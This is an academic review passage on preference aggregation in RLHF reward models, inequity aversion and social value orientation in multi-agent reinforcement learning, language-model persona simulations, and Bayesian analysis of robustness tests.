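Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it fails such basic tests. They note that developers rarely pay two people to judge the same pair, and they prove that if exactly one labeller judges each pair of responses, the fitted reward ranks the Condorcet winner first whenever there is one. Every recorded win rate is then 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda count is its number of wins, and a response that beats all the others has the most.

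The majorities in this theorem are majorities of the recorded votes, so each consists of one person. Take a large population with the same 60–40 split between the two rankings, and let a different randomly chosen person judge each pair. B beats R with probability 60%, B beats G with probability 60%, and R always beats G. The record then shows:

- B as the winner 36% of the time;
- R as the winner 40% of the time;
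- a cycle, with equal rewards for all three, 24% of the time.

The population's majority winner is therefore less likely to come first than R. If one person judges all three pairs, B comes first 60% of the time and R 40%, because the record is that person's ranking. In both cases the theorem is true and the reward model accurately represents the votes it received, but the model provides little information about the population.

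The theorem also treats each prompt separately, whereas a reward model has to generalize across thousands of prompts. If many prompts pose the same choice and the model can't distinguish them, single votes on each prompt add up to win rates of 60%, 60% and 100%, and the fitted reward again ranks R first. So the theorem is a weak explanation of RLHF's success. Xiao and colleagues call the property "largely incidental" because it comes from limited labelling budgets.

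They propose that developers who can afford several labellers per pair record only the majority's choice and fit the reward to that. The fitted reward follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many majority contests each response wins. B wins two, R one and G none. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems already reduce their labels to majority votes, so two developers who both say they use RLHF may be using different voting rules. The change needs a fair number of labellers. If 60% of people prefer B to R, a random panel of five has a majority for B 68% of the time, and a panel of 101 has one 98% of the time.

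### Cycles as responses multiply

Neither version helps if the majority preference is a cycle. Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, some reward ranks every pair the way the majority does if and only if there is no majority cycle. They then prove that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows. Their first theorem assumes impartial culture. With at least three labellers and *n* responses, the probability of a cycle is at least

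1 − *c*₁exp(−*c*₂*n*)

for some positive constants *c*₁ and *c*₂.

We can see why by dividing the responses into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture the groups are independent, and with three labellers each has a 5.6% chance of containing a cycle. Thirty responses make ten groups, so the chance of a cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses it is above 99%.

The second theorem covers a wider family, the Luce model, in which every response has a positive weight. A labeller picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, and repeats the process with the remaining responses. Equal weights give impartial culture. The weights may differ, but they must stay between two fixed bounds as responses are added. Cycles still become almost certain at an exponential rate, but the constants now depend on the bounds and on the number of labellers. The order of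 limits is therefore essential, and the theorem fixes the number of labellers before letting the number of responses grow.

Now fix the responses, give them unequal weights, and let the number of labellers grow instead. In the Luce model, a labeller prefers response *i* to response *j* with probability *wᵢ*/(*wᵢ* + *wⱼ*), where *w* is the weight. More than half of a large panel will therefore almost certainly prefer the response with the higher weight, and majorities that follow the weights can't form a cycle. If every pair has an expected majority of at least ½ + *δ*, then with *m* labellers

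probability of a cycle ≤ ½*n*(*n* − 1) × exp(−2*mδ*²)

For example, with weights of 2.25, 1.5 and 1, the probability of a cycle is about 4% with three labellers and below one in a billion with 1,001. The result reverses if the limits are taken in the opposite order.

The pairwise formula also shows that the Luce model is the Bradley–Terry model with rewards equal to the logarithms of the weights. All the labellers draw their rankings from the same distribution, so the second theorem varies the quality of the responses but assumes that everyone has the same underlying preferences. Its cycles arise by chance in small panels, even when the single-reward assumption is true. The theorem is therefore poor evidence that a diverse public has cyclic preferences, but it gives good reason to be cautious about inferring preferences from the majority votes of a few labellers.

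Liu and colleagues defend their order of limits by arguing that labellers are few while a language model's possible responses are practically unlimited. This describes data collection fairly. But if the aim is to represent millions of users, the relevant panel is enormous. Under the Luce model, any cycles remaining in a panel that large would almost certainly involve responses of nearly equal weight, so it would matter little which one the language model produced. Cycles that persist in a large population require real differences between people, such as three equal groups with rotating rankings.

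One of the paper's extensions does vary preferences in a useful way. It lets a minority of labellers hold any rankings, even coordinated ones, while the rest follow the Luce model. As the number of responses grows, the chance that one of them beats all the others by majority still goes to zero, again because of the size of the panel. Suppose one response has a weight of 9 and 100 rivals each have a weight of 1. Each labeller prefers the first response to any given rival 90% of the time, yet in a panel of three, an average of 2.8 rivals will beat it.

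Papers that cite the theorem can easily leave out the order of limits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) describes the theorem as showing that cycles become almost certain "as the annotator pool grows". For a fixed set of responses with unequal weights, the opposite is true.

### Different types of user

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) divide users into types, each with its own reward function, and assume that each user chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model for their type. They aim to maximize the average reward across users, and they show that RLHF can fail to do so.

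In their example, equal numbers of three types judge summaries of different lengths:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

Medium has the lowest average reward but wins just over 50% of comparisons with each of the others, so it has the highest Borda count. This happens because of the curved response discussed earlier, in which a preference three times as strong has less than three times the effect on the vote. Type A prefers long to medium by 3 units and chooses long 95% of the time, while type C prefers medium to long by only 1 unit but chooses medium 73% of the time.

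More anonymous comparisons wouldn't solve this. A 50–50 vote between two responses can occur when everyone is indifferent, or when a third of people prefer the first response by 4 units and the rest prefer the second by about 1.05. In the second case, the first response is better on average by about 0.63 units. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn average reward from anonymous comparisons alone.

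The remedy is to record who made each comparison. They show that linking just two comparisons by the same person allows a first-order correction to the standard method. If the developer knows every type's preference on every pair, a method can learn the best policy exactly without a reward model. The one they construct uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no method that skips the reward model can learn the best policy exactly while also using the other pairs. A developer who wants to use all the data has to train a separate reward model for each type.

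Their real-world example is less convincing. They estimated rewards for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from a Pew Research Center question that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next vehicle. Borda ranked the third of the four answers highest, but the average reward was highest for the fourth, "not at all likely". Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability changed Borda's winner. The example has a realistic mix of groups, but the respondents were reporting their own plans, not judging which answer an AI system should give. The researchers also chose the question themselves, so the example shows that such reversals can happen with survey data, but not how often they do.

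### How much average utility a method can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how bad a method's result can get, rather than looking for single failures. In their model, each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses by the logit rule, with the same *β* for everyone. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all distributions of utilities. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the best average utility, and a distortion of 3 means that for some population it achieves only a third of the best.

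They compare RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback, which doesn't compute a reward. It looks for a model whose responses would win at least half of comparisons, on average, against those of any rival model. In the five-labeller case it picks B. If the majorities form a cycle, it mixes several responses. The analysis treats direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, as equivalent to RLHF. The bounds depend on the quantity

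*K* = (*β*/2) × (1 + exp(−*β*)) / (1 − exp(−*β*))

which is about 1.08 at *β* = 1, 2.5 at *β* = 5 and 5 at *β* = 10.

| Method | Free to leave the reference model | Must stay close to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | at most *K*², and at least about *β* when *β* is large | at least exponential in *β*, and unlimited for some ways of pairing responses |
| Nash learning | *K* | *K* |
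| Any method with one comparison per user | at least *K* | at least *K* |

These bounds get worse as people choose more consistently. At a low *β*, the probability of choosing a response rises almost in a straight line with its advantage in utility, so vote shares reveal average utility. At a high *β*, people nearly always choose the response they prefer, even if they prefer it only slightly, so their votes no longer show how much they care. *K* measures the curvature of the logit curve as its slope at indifference divided by its average slope from there to the largest possible difference in utility.

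A simple population can come close to the worst case. Suppose *β* is 5 and 32% of users value one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 68% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.2. Users split 50–50 on every pair. The special response has an average utility of 0.32 and the others 0.14, but with one anonymous comparison per user, no method can tell which response is special. If there are many responses, a guess will usually achieve less than half of the possible utility.

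The upper bounds are a strong example of testing a result across preferences. They hold for every distribution of utilities and any number of responses, including populations that nobody would think to simulate. But they depend on the logit rule, the shared *β*, the scale from 0 to 1 and an unlimited supply of comparisons, so they don't hold for every way of choosing. The lower bounds are weaker because they show only that a loss this large occurs for some population.

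The exponential bound for RLHF depends on an especially unusual case. In one example, *β* = 10 and there are three responses, *a*, *b* and *c*. One user in 5,000 values only *b*, at 1, while everyone else values *c* at 1, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0. The reference model almost never produces *c*, so the trained model effectively has to choose between *a* and *b*. On average *a* is worth 500 times as much, but *b* beats *c* slightly more often than *a* does because a few users strongly prefer it. For RLHF to prefer *b*, comparisons with *c* must far outnumber direct comparisons of *a* and *b*, which requires *c* to be about 21,000 times as common in the data as either of them. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether anything similar can happen when the compared responses come from the reference model itself, as they often do in practice, so the bound isn't a forecast of what developers should expect.

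They also apply their results to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the Bradley–Terry model to users' votes. Its ranking could depend on which pairs of models users compare most often, and by design the site shows new and highly ranked models more often.

By 2026, much of the debate had moved from whether pooled RLHF is flawed to what should replace it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. Developers who know everyone's weights can maximize average welfare, limit the harm to any person or group, or follow a randomly chosen person's preferences, which gives nobody a reason to misreport. The paper illustrates these options with real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations,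 language-model responses and trolley problems. This approach makes the choice of voting rule explicit, but it needs data on individuals that anonymous comparisons don't provide.

### What measured disagreement can settle

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) has some of that data. It links the ratings of 1,500 people to detailed profiles of them and was designed to cover topics on which people disagree about values. *PRISM-X* (2026) describes how participants from 75 countries wrote their own opening prompts and rated up to four responses to each. A researcher can therefore compare several judgements by the same person, which Shirali and colleagues' correction requires. But because participants wrote their own prompts, they rarely judged the same responses, so the dataset is badly suited to finding majority cycles. Because it focuses on contested topics, it also probably overstates disagreement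 about tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, a dataset in which at least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can study how people differ on the same prompt. They can also study how consistent each person is, because the median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM. The paper reports that a language model's default responses are too alike to reveal much about what people want, so the dataset uses deliberately varied ones. Measured disagreement therefore depends on the responses as well as the people, and a dataset of near-identical responses could make the single-reward assumption look safer than it is.

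Even ten labellers are too few to show reliably which of two responses to a prompt most of the public prefers. If 60% of the public prefers one response, a random panel of ten will be tied 20% of the time and favour the other response 17% of the time. Some cycles in such panels will come from sampling error, as they do in the Luce model, so a researcher has to compare the observed rate of cycles with the rate expected by chance.

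Some studies of cyclic preferences don't report how often cycles were observed. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tests a training method on cycles that the researchers built by choosing three responses that beat one another on different criteria, such as helpfulness and honesty. This is a good test of whether a method can learn a cycle, but it isn't evidence that labellers produce them. Dong and colleagues used existing data on jokes, sushi and chatbot conversations. They found that a reward model with more detailed features loses less information but exposes more inconsistencies that no single reward can fit. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. A coarser model can therefore make a population look more consistent because it doesn't distinguish the responses that people disagree about.

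*TASTE* (2026) measures cycles in designers' judgements of AI-generated graphics. On all nine criteria, with 80 cases each, the cycle rate was at or below the 21.1% expected from random rankings, and on four it was significantly below. The study concludes that the designers share a weak common ordering and don't form factions. A weak common ordering is plausible, but the test can't rule out every kind of faction. For example, 60% of designers might rank three designs A, B, C while the other 40% rank them C, B, A. Nobody ranks B last, so the preferences are single-peaked, and a panel with an odd number of these designers never produces a cycle. A single reward could match the majority on every pair and still reverse the ranking held by 40% of the designers.

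## Cooperation among learning agents with different social preferences

Labellers who compare a chatbot's responses have little effect on one another, but in many other settings one person's choice changes what others get, so it matters how much people care about each other. A game is mixed-motive when the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, but each gains by defecting. A social preference is a preference about other people's rewards as well as one's own. Researchers have built such preferences into reinforcement-learning agents, which try out actions and gradually repeat the ones that bring more reward. They do this by adding other agents' rewards to the formula for an agent's own reward.

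### Envy and guilt

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published the best-known formula in 1999. In a group of *N* people, person *i* has reward *rᵢ* and utility

*Uᵢ* = *rᵢ* − *α*/(*N* − 1) × Σⱼ max(*rⱼ* − *rᵢ*, 0) − *β*/(*N* − 1) × Σⱼ max(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*, 0)

where the sums run over everyone else. The first sum measures how far the person is behind others and the second how far ahead. Economists call this preference inequity aversion, and often refer to *α* as envy and *β* as guilt.

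The earlier prisoner's dilemma gives each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Someone who defects against a cooperator therefore gets 5 more than the other player, and has a utility of 5 − 5*β*. Cooperating gives a utility of 3, so it is better when *β* is above 0.4. Against a defector, defecting is better for anyone with *α* of zero or more. A person with *β* above 0.4 is therefore a conditional cooperator, who cooperates only if the other player does.

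Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found averages of 0.467 for *α* and 0.331 for *β*. A representative agent with these averages would defect against everyone. But Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which *β* is 0 for 30% of people, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. The mean *β* in that population is 0.315, slightly lower than the measured average, yet 40% of people would return cooperation. Fehr and Schmidt chose these shares to fit earlier experiments, and Nunnari and Pozzi report that researchers still don't agree on the true distribution.

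### One envious agent or five guilty ones

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tests these preferences in groups of five learning agents playing two video games. An agent gains 1 point of reward for each apple it collects, and can give up 1 point to reduce another agent's reward by 50. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and never grow back in an area where all of them have been collected. Selfish agents failed to sustain cooperation in either game.

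The number of inequity-averse agents a group needs to cooperate depends on the type of aversion and on the game. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of five guilty agents regularly did a lot of cleaning. It worked only when every agent in the group had it, because selfish agents could exploit guilty ones. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly. Envy had no benefit in Cleanup, but in Harvest one envious agent among four selfish ones was enough to make harvesting sustainable, because it fined agents that took too much. These fines cancelled out a large part of the group's gains.

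When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties for inequality, the benefit disappeared. This suggests that the preferences helped partly by penalizing selfish actions immediately, long before the shared resource ran out. The result therefore depends on how the agents learn as well as what they prefer. Agents that were better at linking actions to distant consequences might need less guilt or envy.

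The strongest results came at *α* = 5 and *β* = 0.05. This *β* is not directly comparable to the human average of 0.331, because rewards in these games arrive at different times and the agents compare running totals in which older rewards gradually lose weight. If each total keeps 90% of its value from one step to the next, getting one apple ahead lowers an agent's reward by 0.05 in the first step, 0.045 in the second and so on, or 0.5 altogether. The running totals also make envy stronger, and an *α* of 5 is already about 11 times the human average and higher than 4, the largest value in Fehr and Schmidt's population.

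This matters for the finding that one envious agent is enough. Suppose that one of five players is 10 ahead and the other four are level. If one of those four pays 1 to fine the leader 50, the player loses 2.5*α* of disutility from envy but gains 0.75*α* from falling 1 behind the other three. Without guilt, the fine is worth paying for only if 1.75*α* exceeds 1, which requires *α* above 0.57. An agent with *α* = 5 would pay, but a person with the average *α* of 0.467 would not, unless they expected the fine to change the leader's later behaviour. Average guilt would make fining even less attractive, because the fine leaves the former leader 39 behind the player. The experiment therefore supports a claim about one extremely envious agent in five, and a group with one mildly envious member might behave quite differently.

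### Social preferences as an angle

Social value orientation, a measure from social psychology, describes how a person weighs their own reward against other people's. In one version, an angle *θ* sets the weights:

utility = own reward × cos *θ* + others' average reward × sin *θ*

At 0° the person is selfish, at 45° they give their own and others' rewards equal weight, and at 90° they care only about others. At a small negative angle they are competitive and prefer others to get less.

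McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, treated the angle as a target instead. They calculated a reward angle, the arctangent of others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and used

utility = own reward − *w* × |target angle − reward angle|

where *w* sets the strength of the preference. The two formulas can disagree. Suppose an agent at 45° can have 4 while the others get nothing, or 2 while the others get 2 each. The weighted formula rates these outcomes equally, but under the target formula the first misses the target by 45° and the second hits it exactly. A result about "45° agents" under one formula may therefore fail under the other.

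McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with apples in separate patches. For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four at each of three angles. They also trained 80 mixed populations, sampling the angles from normal distributions with five different means and standard deviations from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives the average collective return, a measure of the group's total reward.

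| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | −10 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 1 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 564 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 2 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 6 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 319 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 1,939 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot, but their earnings were very unequal. Most worked for the others' benefit while a few collected the apples. On a scale where 1 is perfect equality, they scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch, compared with 0.76 for the mixed populations with a mean of 75°. McKee and colleagues therefore also compared median returns, which were higher in mixed populations than in uniform ones, at 27.8 against 15.8 in HarvestPatch and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup. They concluded that training in mixed populations produces agents with more general and more successful behaviour.

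The design doesn't separate the effect of mixing preferences from the effect of the mean. The only mean tested in both kinds of population was 45°. At that mean, the mixed populations earned about 100 more in HarvestPatch, but their returns had a standard deviation of 236, and in Cleanup both kinds earned almost nothing. The return of 1,939 in Cleanup could be due to a mean of 75° rather than to the differences between agents. Testing a uniform population at 75° would have helped to settle this. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread slightly raised median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but there was no clear effect of this kind in Cleanup.

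The spreads were also narrow. With a mean of 45° and a standard deviation of 11.3°, about 95% of agents have angles between 23° and 67°. None of these populations had large groups of both selfish agents and altruists, so the experiment can't show what happens when the two groups meet.

### Learning to deal with strangers

Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, used the weighted formula to train agents with a wider range of social preferences. They trained agents at −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in three two-player games, and added a fifth agent at 90° in a game about mushrooms that benefit different players. Agents with higher angles generally cooperated more, whereas agents trained without social preferences all behaved much alike.

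Madhushani and colleagues then trained new selfish agents, some with these varied partners and some with selfish ones, and tested them with unfamiliar partners. The scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent would get 1 if it did best in every test among the agents compared.

| Game | Trained with varied partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
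| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Varied partners helped a little in stag hunt, where cooperating is best if the other player cooperates and defecting is safer otherwise. The new agent learned to match its partner's likely choice. In chicken, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other, it also learned to adapt but scored lower. Madhushani and colleagues attribute the lower score to the tests, most of which used partners that usually defected. Testing with more cooperative partners could have reversed the order of the scores. The smallest differences may also be due to chance, since there were only three training runs for each type of partner.

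In the prisoner's dilemma, the new agent learned to defect against everyone, and the weighted formula suggests why. With the payoffs above, which this experiment also uses, an agent in a single round prefers to cooperate with a cooperator if tan *θ* is above 2/3 (*θ* above about 34°), and with a defector if *θ* is above about 14°. Agents at −15° and 0° therefore always defect, and agents at 60° and 75° always cooperate. Since none of these partners makes its cooperation depend on the new agent's, a selfish new agent loses nothing by defecting.

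An agent with an angle between 14° and 34° would cooperate only with defectors, the reverse of conditional cooperation. No angle from −90° to 90° produces a conditional cooperator in a single round of this game. A modeller could therefore try hundreds of angles in that range without including what appears to be the most common human type.

### Conditional cooperators and free riders

Economists usually measure these types with a public goods game. In *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025), each of four people has 10,000 Hungarian forints and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenter doubles the pot and divides it equally, so each forint a person gives returns half a forint to them but two to the group. Each person also states how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others. By the standard definitions,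 a free rider always gives nothing, and a conditional cooperator gives more when others give more.

*Conditional Cooperation* (Thöni and Volk, 2018) combined 17 replications of the original study, with more than 7,000 observations. Conditional cooperation was the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but very few people gave a fixed amount regardless of what others gave. The shares vary between studies. Among the 96 people in *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game*, 53% were conditional cooperators and 21% were free riders. In the Hungarian study, which asked 265 people about imaginary money, the shares were 80% and 7%.

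The share of people counted as conditional cooperators depends on the definition as well as the sample. The standard rule includes people who always give less than the others, as long as they give more when the others do. The Hungarian researchers reclassified their respondents so that a cooperator must at least match the others or always give more than three quarters of their money. This lowered the share of cooperators to 61% and raised the share of free riders to 24%. Only 43% matched the others' contributions exactly. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy, 2022) identified a quarter of its participants as a distinct group of "strong" conditional cooperators.

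These differences could change the result in the earlier example of two people who decide in turn whether to cooperate. A selfish person who moves first cooperates if more than a third of people would cooperate in return. That person would therefore cooperate if the share is the laboratory study's 53%, or the 43% who match exactly, but defect if it is only the quarter that Fallucchi and colleagues report. This comparison assumes that people who match contributions in a public goods game would also return cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

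The answers may not reveal preferences directly either. *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?* separated possible causes by varying how the others' contributions came about and how much participants could learn from them. At least 40% of conditional cooperation came from factors such as confusion and anchoring (being influenced by an irrelevant number). Inequality aversion explained most of the rest, and reciprocity very little. However, the Hungarian study cites an experiment in which people gave just as much after being told that giving nothing was best for them personally, so confusion about their own interests is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Treating the measured shares as preferences will probably overstate how many people want to match others, so modellers should try versions in which part of the matching is noise.

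### Language models as simulated people

In the experiments with learning agents, the modeller writes each preference as a formula. Many researchers now instead write a description of a person, called a persona, and have a language model act as that person. This makes it easy to include types that the formulas leave out, such as someone who cooperates until a partner cheats. But the modeller no longer knows exactly what preference the agent has, or which details of the persona affect it.

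*The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such details matter. In one experiment, two copies of a language model played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The researchers varied how they presented the same persona (plainly, descriptively or in tabular form), described the game, and presented the record of earlier rounds. They ran each version 30 times. The table gives the largest difference in cooperation between versions, in percentage points.

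| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Record of earlier rounds | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

With GPT-5.2, the cooperation rate was 98.2% with the plain persona and 23.0% with the descriptive one, although both described the same strategy. Depending on which persona they used, a researcher could have reported either a highly cooperative society or a mostly uncooperative one. The other two changes had smaller and less consistent effects, and neither effect was statistically significant for Gemini.

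The format often had a larger effect when a model played a copy of itself than when it played a fixed strategy, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. Switching from the plain to the descriptive persona changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against four fixed strategies and by 75 points against a copy of itself. Claude and Gemini showed the same pattern, as expected if each copy cooperates less when the other does. For DeepSeek, however, the effect was smaller against a copy of itself.

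The second experiment placed 100 simulated people with fixed opinions on a social network for 15 rounds. Ye and colleagues wrote the personas either as bullet points or as prose. Across the two formats, GPT-5.2 chose the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but the same person to respond to only 55.1% of the time. With prose, the simulated people interacted more often with those who disagreed with them, and the network became less divided by opinion. Comparing only the types of action would not have revealed these differences.

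Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that are relevant to the research question from changes that shouldn't affect the result. If a result about echo chambers depends on how strongly like-minded people are connected, the researcher has learned where it applies, but if it depends on the use of bullet points, it is an artifact of the implementation. They recommend sorting changes into these two groups before running the tests. Their own figures come from two simulations and from models that were no longer their developers' best when the audit appeared, so other simulations may be more or less sensitive.

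### A thousand personas from one model

Adding more personas doesn't solve this problem, because personas from the same model can share its errors. Suppose each of *n* personas has an error of the same size and the correlation between any two errors is *ρ*. The average of their answers is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 personas are worth about nine independent ones and 1,000 are worth about ten. No number of personas is worth more than ten. A researcher who ran GPT-5.2 with thousands of plainly written personas might find cooperation everywhere and never discover that another format removes most of it. In that case, the thousands of personas amount to one test repeated. Using several model families is a better check, though their errors may also be correlated because developers train them on similar text.

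Personas may also differ too little from one another. In 2024 James Bisbee and co-authors had ChatGPT answer survey questions in the role of real American respondents. The average answers were close to the real averages, but individual answers varied less. The gap may differ in models newer than the 2023 one they used, but the risk remains if a model gives everyone who fits a description the typical answer for that group. For example, only about 10% of the variation in the Global Preferences Survey is between countries, so personas that always gave their country's average would have about a third of the real standard deviation. Making the model's answers more random would add noise rather than lasting differences between people.

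The result in the prisoner's dilemma with guilt could reverse if every persona had a *β* close to the average of 0.331. Nobody would then cooperate, whereas 40% of people in Fehr and Schmidt's population would return cooperation.

Researchers who use these simulations can reply that a model of society needn't represent every person accurately if it reproduces known effects. *Eco3S* (Wei, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated the decline of China's Grand Canal under the Qing dynasty. In the simulation, rebellion was 125% more common in towns beside the canal than in other towns, close to the 117% in a historical study from 2022. The framework can also restart a simulation from a saved point with one policy changed. If the model makes the same error in both runs, the error may cancel out when they are compared, so the estimated effect of the policy can be more accurate than either run. Jacy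 Reese Anthis and co-authors argued more modestly in 2025 that such simulations are already useful for pilot and exploratory studies, where researchers can check promising results with real people.

The modest case is stronger. Errors cancel only if the policy doesn't change them, and Ye and colleagues' results show that interaction can enlarge a small difference. The match in the canal study is also less precise than it looks. The simulated rebellion rates were 0.54 ± 0.12 beside the canal and 0.24 ± 0.13 elsewhere. If the second rate were higher by its stated margin, the increase would be 46% instead of 125%. The language model may also have learned about the historical study in training. In its automatic mode, the framework revises a simulation until the results look plausible or it reaches a limit, typically ten attempts, which makes it easier to match known history. A more demanding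 test would fix the personas and settings in advance and use them to predict an experiment whose results were still unpublished when the model was trained.

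## Whether surviving the test is evidence about real populations

Changing the preferences in a model only compares it with other models. It doesn't test the model against real people, as predicting the results of an unpublished experiment would. Drawing a conclusion about a real city or electorate takes further premises, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about whether those premises are ever good enough.

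### Four premises

Suppose a result survives a set of preference tests and the modeller concludes that it holds in the target. The argument needs four premises:

1. The result held for every preference distribution tested.
2. The target's distribution is among them, or close enough to one of them.
3. The assumptions that the modeller never varied are adequate for the target, or do not drive the result.
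4. The tests could have failed. If the result did depend on preferences, they would probably have shown it.

A modeller can be wrong to report that a result held every time. A coding error caused the false finding in Bruch and Mare's first housing simulations. Averaging across runs can also hide failures. If a simulated city segregates completely in 80 of 100 runs and stays mixed in the other 20, its average segregation is still high. The modeller has then found a tendency, and should claim no more than a tendency in the real population.

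If the real population's distribution of preferences is unlike those tested, the passes are evidence only about other populations. A run of passes does put an upper bound on the share of distributions that fail, but only among those drawn by the modeller's own sampling rule. How close the tested distributions must be to the real one depends on the result. In Granovetter's riot model, for example, the size of the riot changes abruptly when the standard deviation of people's thresholds passes about 12.2. If a survey estimates the standard deviation at 12 with a margin of error of 1, the modeller has to test the whole range from 11 to 13.

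An assumption that stays the same in every variant can produce the result, as squared loss did in the example of the shared volume setting. To rely on that result, the modeller would need data showing that people's dissatisfaction grows with the square of the distance.

Finally, a test that can't fail provides no evidence. For example, adding the same amount to everyone's ideal volume can't change whether the mean wins a majority vote, so a thousand such variants are no better than one. Thousands of personas from one language model can add almost as little. Reporting only the variants that pass also provides no evidence, because the report would show only passes even if the result depended on preferences.

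### How far preference tests can raise confidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a pass should change the modeller's mind. A result is sound if the model's mechanism produces it in the target, and an artefact if it comes from a simplifying assumption. Suppose the modeller starts with a probability of 0.4 that the result is sound, 0.3 that it is an artefact of the preferences, and 0.3 that it is an artefact of an assumption the tests don't vary. An artefact of the preferences would pass the tests with probability 0.2. The other two kinds of result would always pass, because changing the preferences doesn't affect them.

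To update, the modeller multiplies each starting probability by its corresponding chance of survival, then divides each product by their total, 0.76, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

| The result is | Before | Chance of surviving | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sound | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| an artefact of the preferences | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| an artefact of something never varied | 0.30 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.39 |

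A second set of tests, just as likely to catch an artefact that the first set missed, would raise the probability of soundness to 0.56, and a third would raise it to just under 0.57. No number of further preference tests takes it above

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.3) ≈ 0.57

A sound result would pass the test, and so would an artefact of something the test never varied. The odds between these two explanations therefore stay at four to three in favour of soundness, however many times the result passes. Each pass also makes such an artefact more likely, raising its probability from 0.30 at the start towards 0.43.

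Testing a neglected assumption can raise the probability of soundness more than further preference tests can. Suppose the modeller assigned a probability of 0.3 to the result being an artefact of something never varied, and 0.1 of that belongs to the rule by which people move house. After the first set of preference tests, the modeller varies this rule, and an artefact of it would survive with probability 0.2. If the result passes, the probability of soundness rises to 0.59, which is higher than unlimited preference tests could raise it.

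The ceiling depends on the starting figures, which are invented. With 0.6 for soundness and 0.1 for an unvaried artefact, the ceiling would be 0.86. The example also assumes that exactly one of the three possibilities is true. A real result might depend on both the preferences and the moving rule. It might also be an artefact of the model that happens to be true of the city, or follow from a mechanism that exists in the city but is overridden by another cause.

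Another assumption is that preference tests never expose an artefact of something else. In practice they sometimes do, because adding heterogeneity forces the modeller to make other changes, such as deciding who meets whom. If each set of tests had a 20% chance of exposing an unvaried artefact, ten passes would raise the probability of soundness to 0.93 and there would be no ceiling. Casini and Landes (2024), in *Confirmation by Robustness Analysis*, prove that in their Bayesian model the probability of a hypothesis can approach 1 even when some dependencies between the assumptions remain. In this example, that could happen only if further tests kept making the unvaried artefact less likely.

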